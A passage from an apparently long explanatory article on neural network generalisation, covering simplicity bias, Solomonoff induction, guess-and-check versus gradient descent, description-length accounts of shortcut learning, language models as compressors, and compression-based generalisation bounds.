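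In the last case, one curve of about 50 numbers tripled the average accuracy across 22 tasks. That is a very compact way to store general knowledge, although it is knowledge about a narrow family of problems. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, since the learned curves had the benefit of a search that ReLU did not. And all the networks were small, so the results may not carry over to large models, which have other components that can offset the bias of their activations. (A preference for simplicity can also do harm by steering a network towards a misleading shortcut, as a later section describes.)

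### Solomonoff induction

So far "simple" has meant easy to compress with a particular algorithm, or made of coarse waves. Mingard and colleagues suggest a connection with something more fundamental, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It predicts the next symbol in a sequence of zeros and ones by combining the predictions of every possible computer program. A program $\ell$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$.

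Suppose the sequence so far is 01010101. One program prints "01" forever. Another prints "01" four times and then only zeros, and is, say, ten bits longer. Both programs fit, but the second has about a thousandth of the first's weight, so the method predicts that the pattern will continue. If the tenth symbol is 0, the first program no longer fits.

The method comes with a guarantee. Let $\mu_i(x)$ be the probability that program $i$ gives to the whole sequence $x$, and let $\xi(x)=\sum_i 2^{-\ell_i}\mu_i(x)$ be the weighted total. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so $\xi(x)\ge2^{-\ell_i}\mu_i(x)$. Taking logarithms gives

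$$-\log_2\xi(x)\;\le\;-\log_2\mu_i(x)+\ell_i.$$

The left side is the method's total loss, a penalty that grows whenever the method gives a low probability to the symbol that appears. This loss exceeds that of any program by at most the program's length in bits. If a 100-bit program predicts a sequence of a million symbols well, Solomonoff induction does too, with at most 100 bits of extra loss in total.

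No computer can run Solomonoff induction, however. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents a short proof that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computer program that predicts sequences, there is a sequence whose next symbol is always the one the program considers less likely. A computer can generate this sequence, but the program never gives the correct symbol a probability above one half, so it fails to learn the sequence. Therefore, no program can learn to predict every computable sequence.

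### Simple in which language?

Like this method, neural networks rule out no hypothesis and favour simpler ones exponentially. Mingard and colleagues cautiously suggest exploring this connection, but Sterkenburg doubts that it will prove fruitful.

The difficulty, as the first section noted, is that program lengths depend on the programming language. The difference between two languages is at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, so it can matter a lot for a string as short as a table of 128 answers. Ebtekar and colleagues also cite a result showing that, for sequences of any fixed length, the language can be chosen to give Solomonoff's method practically any starting distribution over them.

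Any prior amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language. Given a prior $P$, one can design a code in which each function $f$ takes about $\log_2\frac{1}{P(f)}$ bits, so that likely functions have short descriptions. Even the network with $\sigma_w=8$, which generalised badly, follows Occam's razor perfectly when description length is measured in a code made from its own prior.

Sterkenburg also questions how much simplicity contributes to Solomonoff's guarantee. The proof above works for any choice of positive weights on the programs, with $\log_2(1/w_i)$ in place of $\ell_i$. Approximating the method offers little guidance either, because any computable learner counts as an approximation if the language is chosen suitably. Sterkenburg accepts that the bias Mingard and colleagues found may be significant, but concludes that identifying it "can only be a starting point", since one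 still has to find out which kinds of data it suits.

This is a good objection to treating the network's prior as a stand-in for a universal one, but it weakens the experiments less. Mingard and colleagues measured complexity with an existing compressor, not a code tailored to their networks after the fact, and this measure correlated with generalisation on target after target. Their finding that networks with ordinary weights share a preference with a widely used compressor doesn't depend on an objective notion of simplicity. It is still unexplained why so much real data suits both the networks and the compressor.

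Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity in the absolute sense is a dead end, and propose accessibility in its place. A predictor is accessible if a short program can produce it with the help of everything the learner already has, such as software libraries, stored data or the internet. They call this stock of information the learner's vantage point and write it as $q$. They then let Solomonoff's programs read $q$, which gives a predictor $M^q$. Let $L$ stand for total loss, as above. For any rival predictor with code $p$, they prove that

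$$L(M^q,x)-L(p,x)\;\le\;I^q(p:x)+c,$$

where $c$ depends only on the choice of a reference computer. The term $I^q(p:x)$ is the amount of information about the data $x$ that $p$ contains and $q$ does not. A program with next year's football results written into it would beat $M^q$ at predicting them, but nobody can write that program today. A long program that is available to download counts as accessible, because a short command can fetch it.

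The choice of language matters much less on this account, since a learner with access to a better language can find it in $q$. We have to ask what information the learner starts from instead of which language to measure simplicity in, and that question at least has a factual answer in each case. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that the vantage point for an untrained network might consist of common computing operations, and for a pretrained one it could include the training data or the weights.

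Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only relative. $M^q$ may predict badly, but no realistic alternative would do much better. Sterkenburg's point about approximations still applies, because no computer can run $M^q$ and the theorem does not show which practical networks come closer to it. Ebtekar and colleagues see preliminary signs that current AI systems roughly approximate this ideal. They leave open whether the preference for simple functions found in networks with random weights extends to everything a short program can compute.

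## Weights drawn at random compared with weights found by gradient descent

Networks with random weights already tend to compute simple functions, and Mingard and colleagues were able to use this bias to predict roughly how complex the functions found by training would be. Gradient descent may add a bias of its own. To find out, researchers compare ordinary training with drawing weights at random until a network fits the training data. Both methods use the same architecture, so if one predicts new cases better, the difference comes from how it chose the weights.

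### What gradient descent prefers

In the first section's two-weight network, gradient descent from zero found the smallest weights that fit. A second example shows why. Suppose the training data require only that

$$w_1+2w_2=5.$$

The pairs (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−95, 50) all fit, as do infinitely many others. Gradient descent reduces the squared error $(w_1+2w_2-5)^2$, whose gradient is

$$2\,(w_1+2w_2-5)\times(1,\,2).$$

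The first factor changes during training, but the direction (1, 2) does not, so every step changes the second weight by twice as much as the first. With a step size of 0.05, the weights move from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), and each further step halves the remaining distance to (1, 2).

This is the smallest solution. Its distance from zero is $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24, while the solution (5, 0) is 5 away. The solutions form a straight line, and the shortest route from zero to a line meets it at a right angle. Here that route runs in the direction (1, 2). From another starting point, gradient descent finds the solution nearest to that point. If it starts at (2, −1), it ends at (3, 1).

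Researchers call this kind of preference, which comes from the learning rule, implicit bias. Pakman and colleagues credit Soudry and colleagues (2018) with a related result for classifiers: if a flat boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin boundary, which is the one farthest from its nearest training example.

The preference is harder to identify in deep networks. According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), researchers believe implicit bias is a key factor in generalisation, but their theoretical understanding of it is still limited.

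### Guess and check

Each setting of a network's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Only a small part of this space contains networks that fit the training data. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the volume hypothesis, that networks that generalise well take up far more of this part than those that do not. If this is right, almost any method that fits the data will probably find a good network, and the architecture explains most of generalisation.

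The direct test is an algorithm called guess and check. It draws all the weights at random, keeps the network if it classifies every training example correctly, and otherwise starts again. This is equivalent to drawing functions from the prior and rejecting any that get a training example wrong.

Drawing random weights until a network fits its training set is too slow for all but tiny training sets. A network that answered at random would fit 16 examples from two classes once in 65,536 tries and 32 examples once in 4.3 billion. With ten classes and 30 examples, it would need about $10^{30}$ tries.

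Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, an early convolutional design, with more than 10,000 weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The training sets had 2 to 32 images from two classes of digits or photographs. A network this large can fit such a set and still misclassify 10,000 test images. But they found that guess and check was about as accurate on new images as stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step.

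Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar losses, after rescaling the weights to make the losses comparable. Loss is the error measure that training reduces, and it keeps falling after every answer is right because it also depends on how confident the answers are. According to their slides for a talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*, SGD does much better without this grouping by loss, since most of the networks that guess and check finds have higher losses. Finding networks with low loss is part of what gradient descent does, so the grouping removes some of the effect under study.

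### The effect of better starting weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the near-tie to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from the same wide range of weights they used for guessing. Weights that large produce large outputs, so the loss is tiny as soon as the network classifies every training example correctly. The gradients are then tiny too, so training nearly stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to some examples. Engineers normally scale the starting weights to the size of each layer, which avoids this.

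Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks from SGD and 2,000 from guess and check, all of which fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD's starting weights were drawn from a wide range, its networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, SGD averaged 96.3%. The range makes no difference to guess and check, because rescaling the weights of a ReLU layer does not change which output is largest.

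Choosing between two digits at random gives 50% accuracy, so guess and check achieved about 71% of SGD's improvement over chance with standard starting weights. A good part of the ability to generalise from 16 images therefore does not need gradient descent.

Peleg and Hein also used networks found by guess and check as starting weights for SGD. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but further training almost always improved their accuracy on new images. Networks as good as those SGD finds must therefore be a small minority of the networks that fit the training data, which contradicts the volume hypothesis, at least for training sets this small.

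They also varied the width and depth of the networks, using up to 32 training images. Widening the layers made SGD more accurate and hardly affected guess and check. Adding layers made guess and check less accurate and either reduced SGD's accuracy or left it unchanged. They concluded that the benefit of width comes from the learning rule and the harm from depth comes from the architecture. The conclusion about depth may not hold for larger training sets, where deep networks often do very well.

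### Estimating volumes instead of guessing

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They used methods from molecular simulation, rather than waiting for random weights to fit the data, to estimate the volume of weight space that corresponds to each combination of training and test performance. The "entropy" in the title is the logarithm of this volume. On four tasks, typical networks with low training loss generally matched or outperformed networks trained with SGD on new cases. The advantage was greater in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

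Pakman and colleagues noticed that Peleg and Hein had used very small training sets, and suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They tested sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, split equally among ten classes. To make counting possible, they used binary networks, in which every weight is −1 or 1. Their base model has 75,958 weights, so there are $2^{75{,}958}$ possible networks, a number with 22,866 digits.

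They wanted to estimate $g(A,Q)$, the number of networks with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. The Wang-Landau algorithm, which comes from statistical physics, does this with a random walk:

1. Start from any weights, and set the estimate of $g$ to 1 for every combination of accuracies.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (three to nine in most runs) and compute the new accuracies, $A'$ and $Q'$.
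3. Keep the change with probability $g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')$, or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise undo it.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor $f$, which starts at 2.718.
5. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace $f$ with its square root, reset the visit counts and continue. Stop when $f$ is almost exactly 1.

Suppose one combination contains a million networks and another contains ten. A random flip is 100,000 times as likely to lead from the rare combination to the common one as the other way. With correct estimates, step 3 accepts only one in 100,000 of the moves towards the common combination and all the moves back, so the walk spends equal time in both. If an estimate is too low, the walk visits that combination too often, and step 4 raises the estimate. This lets the algorithm count networks so rare that random guessing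 would never find one.

Pakman and colleagues limited the walk to networks with at most five training mistakes and to a ten-point range of test accuracy. They divided this range among several walkers running in parallel, but the longest run still took 645 hours.

In the table, the first number in each pair is the most common test accuracy among networks that make no training mistakes, which a network drawn at random from that group would almost certainly have. The second is the average test accuracy after gradient descent on the full training set. The deeper model has an extra convolutional layer, and the wider model has 128 units instead of 64 in its hidden fully connected layer.

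| Images | Model | 30 examples (%) | 300 examples (%) | 600 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST digits | Deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST digits | Wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | Base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | Deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
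| Fashion-MNIST clothing | Wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

For the base model on digits, the accuracy gap between gradient descent and random sampling shrank from 30.2 points with 30 examples to 13.5 with 600. The other five gaps also shrank over this range, although the deeper model's gap on digits grew again between 300 and 600 examples. Chance accuracy on digits is 10%, so the base model's random sampling achieved 38% of gradient descent's improvement over chance with 30 examples and 83% with 600.

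Pakman and colleagues conclude that the learning rule matters most when data is scarce and the architecture matters more as data grows. In percentage points, the advantage of gradient descent shrank with more data on both digits and clothing. The support is less clear if one compares mistakes, because the ratio of the random networks' mistakes to the trained networks' fell for all three models on clothing but rose for all three on digits. For the base model, it rose from 1.7 with 30 digits to 2.2 with 600.

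The gap also depends on the version of gradient descent. With small batches, the base model reached only 81.7% on 600 digits, which narrowed the gap to 6.7 points.

### What the binary networks leave open

Restricting weights to −1 and 1 removes part of what the experiment is meant to measure. Gradient descent favours small final weights in the two-weight example, but it cannot do so here because all weight settings are equally far from zero. It also cannot adjust a binary weight gradually, so Pakman and colleagues used BinaryConnect, which trains continuous weights in the background and runs the network with their signs. The bias of this method may differ from that of ordinary training.

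Peleg and Hein's largest training set was only a hundredth the size of the full MNIST training set, and the table does not show whether the gap would close with more data. They also used different tasks and methods from Yang and colleagues, so the amount of data may not fully explain why the two groups' results conflict.

The two studies of random sampling also differ on the effect of width. Pakman and colleagues found that the wider model was more accurate than the base model under random sampling in five of six cases, whereas Peleg and Hein found that width had almost no effect. Pakman and colleagues attribute such differences to the particular networks and datasets.

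They also argue that the volume hypothesis follows from the preference for simple functions and is not a separate explanation. How well a set of weights that fits the training data generalises depends on the correct answers for new cases. If the correct answers follow a simple rule, and simple functions take up most of the weight space that fits the training data, most networks that fit will generalise.

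### A small network inside a large one

The counting argument in the previous section showed that functions which come up often must be simple, but not that simple functions come up often. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proved the second claim for functions that a small network can compute. The paper calls the small network the teacher and the large network, whose weights are drawn at random, the student. The student can copy the teacher in a huge number of ways, because most of its weights don't affect its output when it does.

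Take networks with one hidden layer and one output, and let every weight be −1, 0 or 1. There are $k$ inputs, the teacher has $h$ hidden units, and the student has $H$. The student computes the teacher's function if $h$ of its hidden units have the same incoming and outgoing weights as the teacher's, and each spare unit has an outgoing weight of 0. A spare unit then contributes nothing to the output, so its $k$ incoming weights can be anything. This fixes $kh$ incoming weights and all $H$ outgoing weights. Each takes the required value with probability 1/3, so the probability $P$ that a random student computes the teacher's function satisfies

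$$P\;\ge\;3^{-(kh+H)}.$$

If the networks have 10 inputs, and the teacher has 2 hidden units and the student has 100, the student has 1,100 weights. Only 20 + 100 = 120 of them need particular values to compute the teacher's function, and the other 980 are free. So at least $3^{980}$ settings, or about $10^{467}$, compute that function. If a function instead needs all 1,100 weights to have particular values, reordering the 100 hidden units gives about $10^{158}$ settings that compute it, so a random draw is more than $10^{300}$ times less likely to produce it than the teacher's function.

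This yields a limit on how much data guess and check needs. On average, it would draw a copy of the teacher within $1/P$ tries, and a copy always fits the data. It therefore chooses from roughly $1/P$ functions, however many the student could compute in principle. Buzaglo and colleagues proved that its error is below $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of training examples is larger than

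$$\frac{\ln(1/P)+3\ln(2/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

In this case, an error below 10% with 95% probability requires about 1,430 training examples. The standard limit from the previous section, applied to all the functions the student's 1,100 weights could represent, would require about 12,100. If someone knew in advance that two hidden units were enough, about 270 would do.

Each additional hidden unit in the student adds one weight that must be 0, which raises the number of examples needed by only about 11. In deeper networks, a spare unit connects to many units in the next layer, so switching it off takes more zeros and therefore more examples. The number of examples needed falls again if every unit has a scale factor, as in many practical designs, because a single zero then switches the unit off.

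The proof assumes that some small network, the teacher, gives the correct label for every possible input. Nobody has found a network of any size with zero test error on real images, even on MNIST digits. Buzaglo and colleagues therefore calculated how small the teacher would have to be for their limit to match the performance of actual networks. To match ResNet50's 25% error on ImageNet, the teacher could have at most about 159,000 weights, with a twentieth as many channels in each layer as ResNet50. Nobody knows whether such a network exists, and training might not find it if it did.

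### The same argument for continuous weights

Ordinary networks have continuous weights, and the probability that a random real number is exactly 0 is zero, so the count above gives only $P\ge0$, which is useless. Madhow and Wang solved this problem for ReLU networks of any depth in *Deep lifts* (October 2026).

In this construction, each weight copied from the small network can lie anywhere in a short interval around its original value, provided the output barely changes. Each spare unit gets a strongly negative bias term (a constant added to its sum) and only small incoming weights from the copied units. Its sum is therefore negative, so ReLU turns it into 0 and the unit's outgoing weights can take any values. The resulting set of large networks has a positive volume.

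The theorem concerns a large network of width $W$ and depth $D$ whose weights lie between $-M$ and $M$, where $M$ is at least 1. It makes three main assumptions:

- The $n$ training inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution over a bounded range.
- The labels are the exact values of a function $f$, without noise.
- Some smaller network, of width $w$ and depth $d$ and with weights in the same range, matches $f$ to within $\tau/2$ on every possible input.

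Now draw a network uniformly at random from all the large ones that match every training label to within $\tau$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new inputs on which its output is wrong by more than $\tau$ is less than

$$\frac{C\,wWD\log q+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $C$ depends only on the numbers of inputs and outputs, and $\log q$ is at most $d+2$ times the logarithm of a product of the other quantities. Without the logarithms, the error falls at the rate

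$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}.$$

Doubling the number of examples halves the limit on the error. Doubling the width $W$ roughly quadruples the number of weights in a wide network but only doubles the limit, ignoring logarithmic factors. The random draw does not depend on $w$ or $d$, and the result holds for every small network that matches $f$, so the most compact one determines the limit.

The theorem describes how the error scales but gives no useful figure for networks of modest size. For example, suppose the large network has width 100, depth 5 and ten inputs between −1 and 1, the small one has width 5 and depth 2, $M=1$, and the tolerance is 0.01. Even with $C=1$, the general formula gives an error below 100% only with more than about 130,000 examples, roughly three times the number of weights in the large network. The benefit appears when $W$ is much larger than $w$ and $d$.

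Madhow and Wang also allow $m$ of the labels to be wrong, under some extra conditions. The rate becomes $W(wD+m)d/n$, again without logarithms. If 1% of the labels are wrong, they add at least $W/100$ to this rate, so for any network 100 or more units wide the bound is at least 1 and guarantees nothing.

Random sampling is admittedly an unrealistic learning rule, since nobody can draw uniformly from all the networks that fit a real dataset. It was chosen because any generalisation it achieves must come from the architecture. The theorem bounds the error of random sampling but does not compare that error with gradient descent's.

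### A case where gradient descent provably wins

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved results comparing randomly drawn weights with weights found by gradient descent for matrix factorisation. The task is to fill in the missing entries of a table of numbers from the known ones by writing the table as a product of matrices. A network with no activation function computes such a product because it only multiplies by weights and adds. The paper also covers some versions with activation functions.

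Suppose the top row of a table is 1, 2 and the bottom row is 2 and an unknown number. If the rows are proportional, the missing number is 4, but a product of matrices can produce any number there. Gradient descent started near zero tends to find tables of low rank, whose rows are combinations of a few patterns, which makes 4 more likely.

Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check gets worse at this task as the network gets wider. To their knowledge, this is the first proof that it does worse than gradient descent. Width has this effect because each entry in a product of two random matrices is a sum with one random term per hidden unit. When there are very many terms, the entries behave like independent random numbers, so the known entries give no information about the missing one. The wide network can still represent narrow networks that would fill it in correctly, but the weight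 settings that do so are too small a share of the possible settings to affect a typical draw.

Depth has the opposite effect in their theory, where guess and check generalises better as the number of layers grows. In Peleg and Hein's experiments on images, however, extra layers made guess and check generalise worse.

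## Coloured digits and language models: learning measured as compression

A preference for simple functions must weaken as examples accumulate, because a complicated rule that is nearly always right eventually does better than a simple one that is often wrong. The minimum description length principle makes this trade-off precise by measuring both complexity and mistakes in bits.

Suppose Alice and Bob have the same images, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have a model that gives the correct label a probability $p$, she can send that label in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is 1 bit if $p$ is 50%, 0.07 bits if it is 95% and 4.3 bits if it is 5%. If Bob doesn't have the model, Alice must send it first. This is a two-part code. For a model $\theta$ that takes $L(\theta)$ bits to describe, the total length is

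$$L(\theta)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log_2 p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

Say a crude rule takes 100 bits to describe and then costs 0.5 bits per label, while a better one takes 1,000 bits and costs 0.05 bits per label. For 500 labels, the crude rule needs 350 bits in total and the better one 1,025. For 10,000 labels, they need 5,100 and 1,500. In general, the more complex rule gives the shorter total once the number of examples exceeds

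$$N^*=\frac{L_2-L_1}{d_1-d_2},$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the lengths of the simple and complex rules and $d_1$ and $d_2$ their costs per label. Here that is 900/0.45 = 2,000 examples. (As with the prior over functions, a cost of $L$ bits corresponds to a prior probability of $2^{-L}$.)

### What a network costs in bits

The number of bits needed to describe a neural network is hard to determine. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) showed for two standard image collections that sending every weight in 32 bits takes far too many bits to be useful. The table gives the length, in thousands of bits, of a message that sends all the training labels to someone who already has the images.

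| Method | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain listing of the labels | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part code, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Two-part code, compressed weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The prequential code in the last row sends no weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on an architecture, starting weights and a learning rule. Alice encodes the first block of labels using the untrained network's predictions and sends it to Bob. Both then train identical networks on that block, which Alice uses to encode the second block and Bob uses to decode it. They retrain on both blocks for the third, and so on. At the end Bob has all the labels and can train the same final network as Alice.

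The length of this code can be used to calculate how much information is needed to learn the final network. Suppose the first 100 labels take 1 bit each, the next 100 take 0.5, the next 200 take 0.2 and the last 600 take 0.1. The total is 250 bits. If the final network also needs 0.1 bits per label, someone who had it from the start could have sent all 1,000 labels in 100 bits. The other 150 bits are the information needed to learn it. They equal the area between the learning curve and its final level on a graph of loss against the number of examples. On this measure, a model is simple if the network can learn it from few examples.

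But those 150 bits all encode labels, so it isn't obvious that they measure the network. Blier and Ollivier argued informally that the code must contain the model, because Bob ends up with it. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. On average, the excess is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, in a code suited to the weights this training procedure tends to produce. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correlation between the excess and the generalisation error was above 0.9.

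The prequential code for the digits was 2% as long as the plain listing, and the network that achieved this was 99.5% accurate on new images. The 2% leaves out what Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) counts the architecture, starting weights, optimiser and data augmentation as part of this agreement, and treats it as at most as long as the source code plus the software libraries. A large file of trained weights can therefore contain very little information of its own, because anyone with the program, its random seed and the training data can reproduce it.

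The prequential code can't compress random labels. Blier and Ollivier note that a network can fit them, but that doing so doesn't help it predict the next label.

### Coloured digits

If networks behave like compressors, the formula for $N^*$ should predict when they switch from one rule to another. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* by training a network to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. The network could use the digit's shape or its colour, which the researchers had made red or green. They divided the images into two groups, which they call environments. Red meant 5 or more in one environment and less than 5 in the other.

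In the first experiment, three quarters of the images came from the first environment, so colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time. With a rule based on colour, encoding each label takes about 0.81 bits. A rule based on shape can reduce this to almost nothing, but it takes far more examples to learn because handwriting varies so much. The theory therefore predicts that the network will use colour when it has few examples and shape when it has many.

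To predict the switching point, Marty and colleagues estimated each rule's description length and the code length per label when using that rule. For the description length, they trained networks on images with every feature except one shuffled, then measured the area under the learning curve and above its final level. They measured the code length per label on new images from the original mixture. They also included half-learned rules, such as a rough sense of digit shapes, which have shorter descriptions but predict less well. For each training set size, they predicted the rule with the smallest total of its description length and the code length of all the training labels.

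They then trained ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on training sets of different sizes. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled a feature among the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. They repeated the comparison with different amounts of noise and different features. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

The formula also explains the direction of the changes. Making colour less reliable raises $d_1$, so the network should stop using colour sooner, and it did. Real networks differed from the theory mainly in how they switched. The theory predicts an abrupt change, but they shifted gradually and used both features for a while. The theory does not cover this mixture because it considers only rules that use the features separately.

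The agreement is impressive, but the prediction is not fully independent, because the description lengths come from training the same kind of network on each feature separately. The experiment shows that the speed at which a network learns each feature alone predicts which one it will use when several are available. It doesn't show that networks tend to use features that are simple by some outside standard. Sterkenburg asks which language simplicity should be measured in, and here the language is the network itself. The theory also doesn't explain why gradient descent, which never calculates a total in bits, should behave as if it did. Marty and colleagues tested only small fully connected networks because measuring a single learning curve requires training many networks from scratch.

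### Too little data and too much

The first experiment is an example of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy cue that happens to go with the right answer. In a well-known case, a network that has to tell water birds from land birds looks at the background instead of the bird. With few examples, this shortcut gives the shortest total description, but it fails on a photo of a duck on a lawn. More data can fix this if it includes enough such photos that the shortcut no longer gives the shortest total description.

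A second experiment produced the opposite problem. Marty and colleagues made the two environments equally common, so colour alone did not help predict the label. They also flipped 15% of the labels at random, so any rule based on shape could be at most 85% accurate and needed at least 0.61 bits to encode each label. But they coloured the digits after flipping the labels, so anyone who knew which environment an image came from could tell its label from the colour without error.

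A network could identify the environment from a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels at the right edge of the image. Each of the two environments had its own 50 random patterns, so a network had to memorise 100 patterns to use the watermark. This rule is long but makes almost no mistakes once learned. The networks relied on shape when the training set was of intermediate size and on the watermark when it was larger. A network that relies on the watermark would fail in a new environment with unfamiliar watermarks, although its accuracy on new images from the two old environments would keep improving.

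By the formula, more patterns raise $L_2$ and should delay the move from shape to the watermark, as should fewer wrong labels. If only 5% of the labels were flipped, encoding them from shape would take at least 0.29 bits per label, and the move would need about twice as many examples, provided the description lengths stayed the same.

In such cases, there is a range of dataset sizes, large enough to rule out the shortcut but too small to justify encoding the watermark, in which the shortest description is also the robust one. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data can therefore make a network more robust. This is hard to apply because finding the range requires knowing which features are reliable. They also suggest that training on varied data beforehand makes robust rules easier to learn. If so, a pretrained network could stop relying on shortcuts after fewer examples.

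### How a language model compresses text

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so it can be used like Alice's classifier. The method is arithmetic coding, which represents a whole text as one number between 0 and 1. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) describes how the encoder starts with the whole interval, divides it among the possible symbols in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the actual symbol's part, and repeats the division within that part for the next symbol.

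Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 1/2 as the first word, and its part of the interval runs from 0 to 0.5. After "the", the model gives "cat" a probability of 1/4, and its part is the stretch from 0.25 to 0.375. The three binary digits 010 are enough to identify that stretch. Bob has the same model, so he can divide the interval in the same way and recover both words exactly. The length is $\log_2 2+\log_2 4=3$ bits. In a longer text, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) sets out, every token adds a term of the same kind, so the total comes to about

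$$\log_2\frac{1}{p(x_1)}+\log_2\frac{1}{p(x_2\mid x_1)}+\log_2\frac{1}{p(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)}+\cdots$$

Training a language model reduces this same quantity. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) concludes that current training methods already aim for maximum compression, even if nobody uses the resulting model to compress files. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) traces the combination of a predictive model with arithmetic coding to a 1984 paper by Cleary and Witten. It also reports that two large language models, Llama 2 and Chinchilla, compressed both text and images significantly better than the best conventional methods.

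Such comparisons usually count only the compressed data, not the weights that Bob needs to decode it, so a model can compress text well by this measure even if its weights take up a lot of space. A model with 10 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 160 billion bits. If it saves 2 bits per token compared with an ordinary compressor, Alice has to send 80 billion tokens before the savings equal the size of the weights. With the prequential code she can avoid sending the weights, but Bob then has to repeat the training run.

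### Guarantees from compressed weights

Compressing the weights matters for a different reason, because it can prove that a network will generalise. The section on untrained networks gave an error limit for a learner that picks one of $N$ functions and fits $m$ examples perfectly. If a network's weights compress to $C$ bits in a code chosen before seeing the data, one can replace $\ln N$ with $C\ln 2$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is then at most

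$$\frac{C\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

With 60,000 training examples, the 8.6 million bits of uncompressed weights in the table give a limit of about 9,900%. Researchers call a limit above 100% vacuous because it rules nothing out. If the weights could be compressed to 10,000 bits without spoiling the fit, the limit would be about 12%.

Language models don't fit their training text perfectly, so they need a different formula. For an error measure between 0 and 1 and independent examples, a standard version is

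$$\text{error on new data}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first useful limits for language models, including some with over 800 million weights. It compressed the difference between the random starting weights and the trained ones. Larger models had more compressed representations of the data and better limits, which is evidence against the view that they generalise less because they have more room to memorise.

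But these limits treated each document as one example. Since there are far fewer documents than tokens, $m$ was small and the compression had to be severe. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), the only models that met them were compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text. The 2024 paper counted tokens instead and obtained useful limits for models with up to 70 billion weights. If a document has a thousand tokens, a thousandfold increase in $m$ shrinks the square root above by a factor of about 32. (The tokens in a document depend on each other, so the proof can't simply treat them as independent examples.)

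Wilson's 2025 argument that deep learning is not mysterious relies on limits of this kind. The 2026 result of Yang, Shi and colleagues replaces the compressed file with the excess length of the prequential code, so the main term can be measured from training alone, without held-out data or a clever way to compress the weights.

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the training data. A network that has memorised the watermarks could have a strong guarantee for images from the two old environments and still fail in a third. For language models, the guarantees cover the average quality of next-token predictions, not whether answers are true or whether the model can solve unfamiliar problems.

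They also take the compressed network as given. The formula shows that a network which compresses well and fits well will generalise, but it doesn't explain why training found such a network. Part of the reason must lie in the data, since random labels have no short description. The rest lies in the inductive bias, and a guarantee for one trained network cannot separate the two.

### Do separately trained networks share weight directions?

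If an architecture strongly shaped what networks learn, networks trained on different tasks might have similar weights. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) claim something close to this in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*. They analysed more than 1,200 models and report that, within one architecture, each layer's weights vary mainly along a few shared directions, regardless of task or starting weights. On their project page, they suggest that architecture determines these directions more than data does.

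Three tiny networks with two weights each, (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), illustrate a shared direction. All three lie on one line, so once the line is known, a single number describes each network. For real models, Kaushik and colleagues stacked the corresponding weights from many networks, subtracted an average, and looked for the directions that account for most of the remaining variation. They then rebuilt each network using only those directions.

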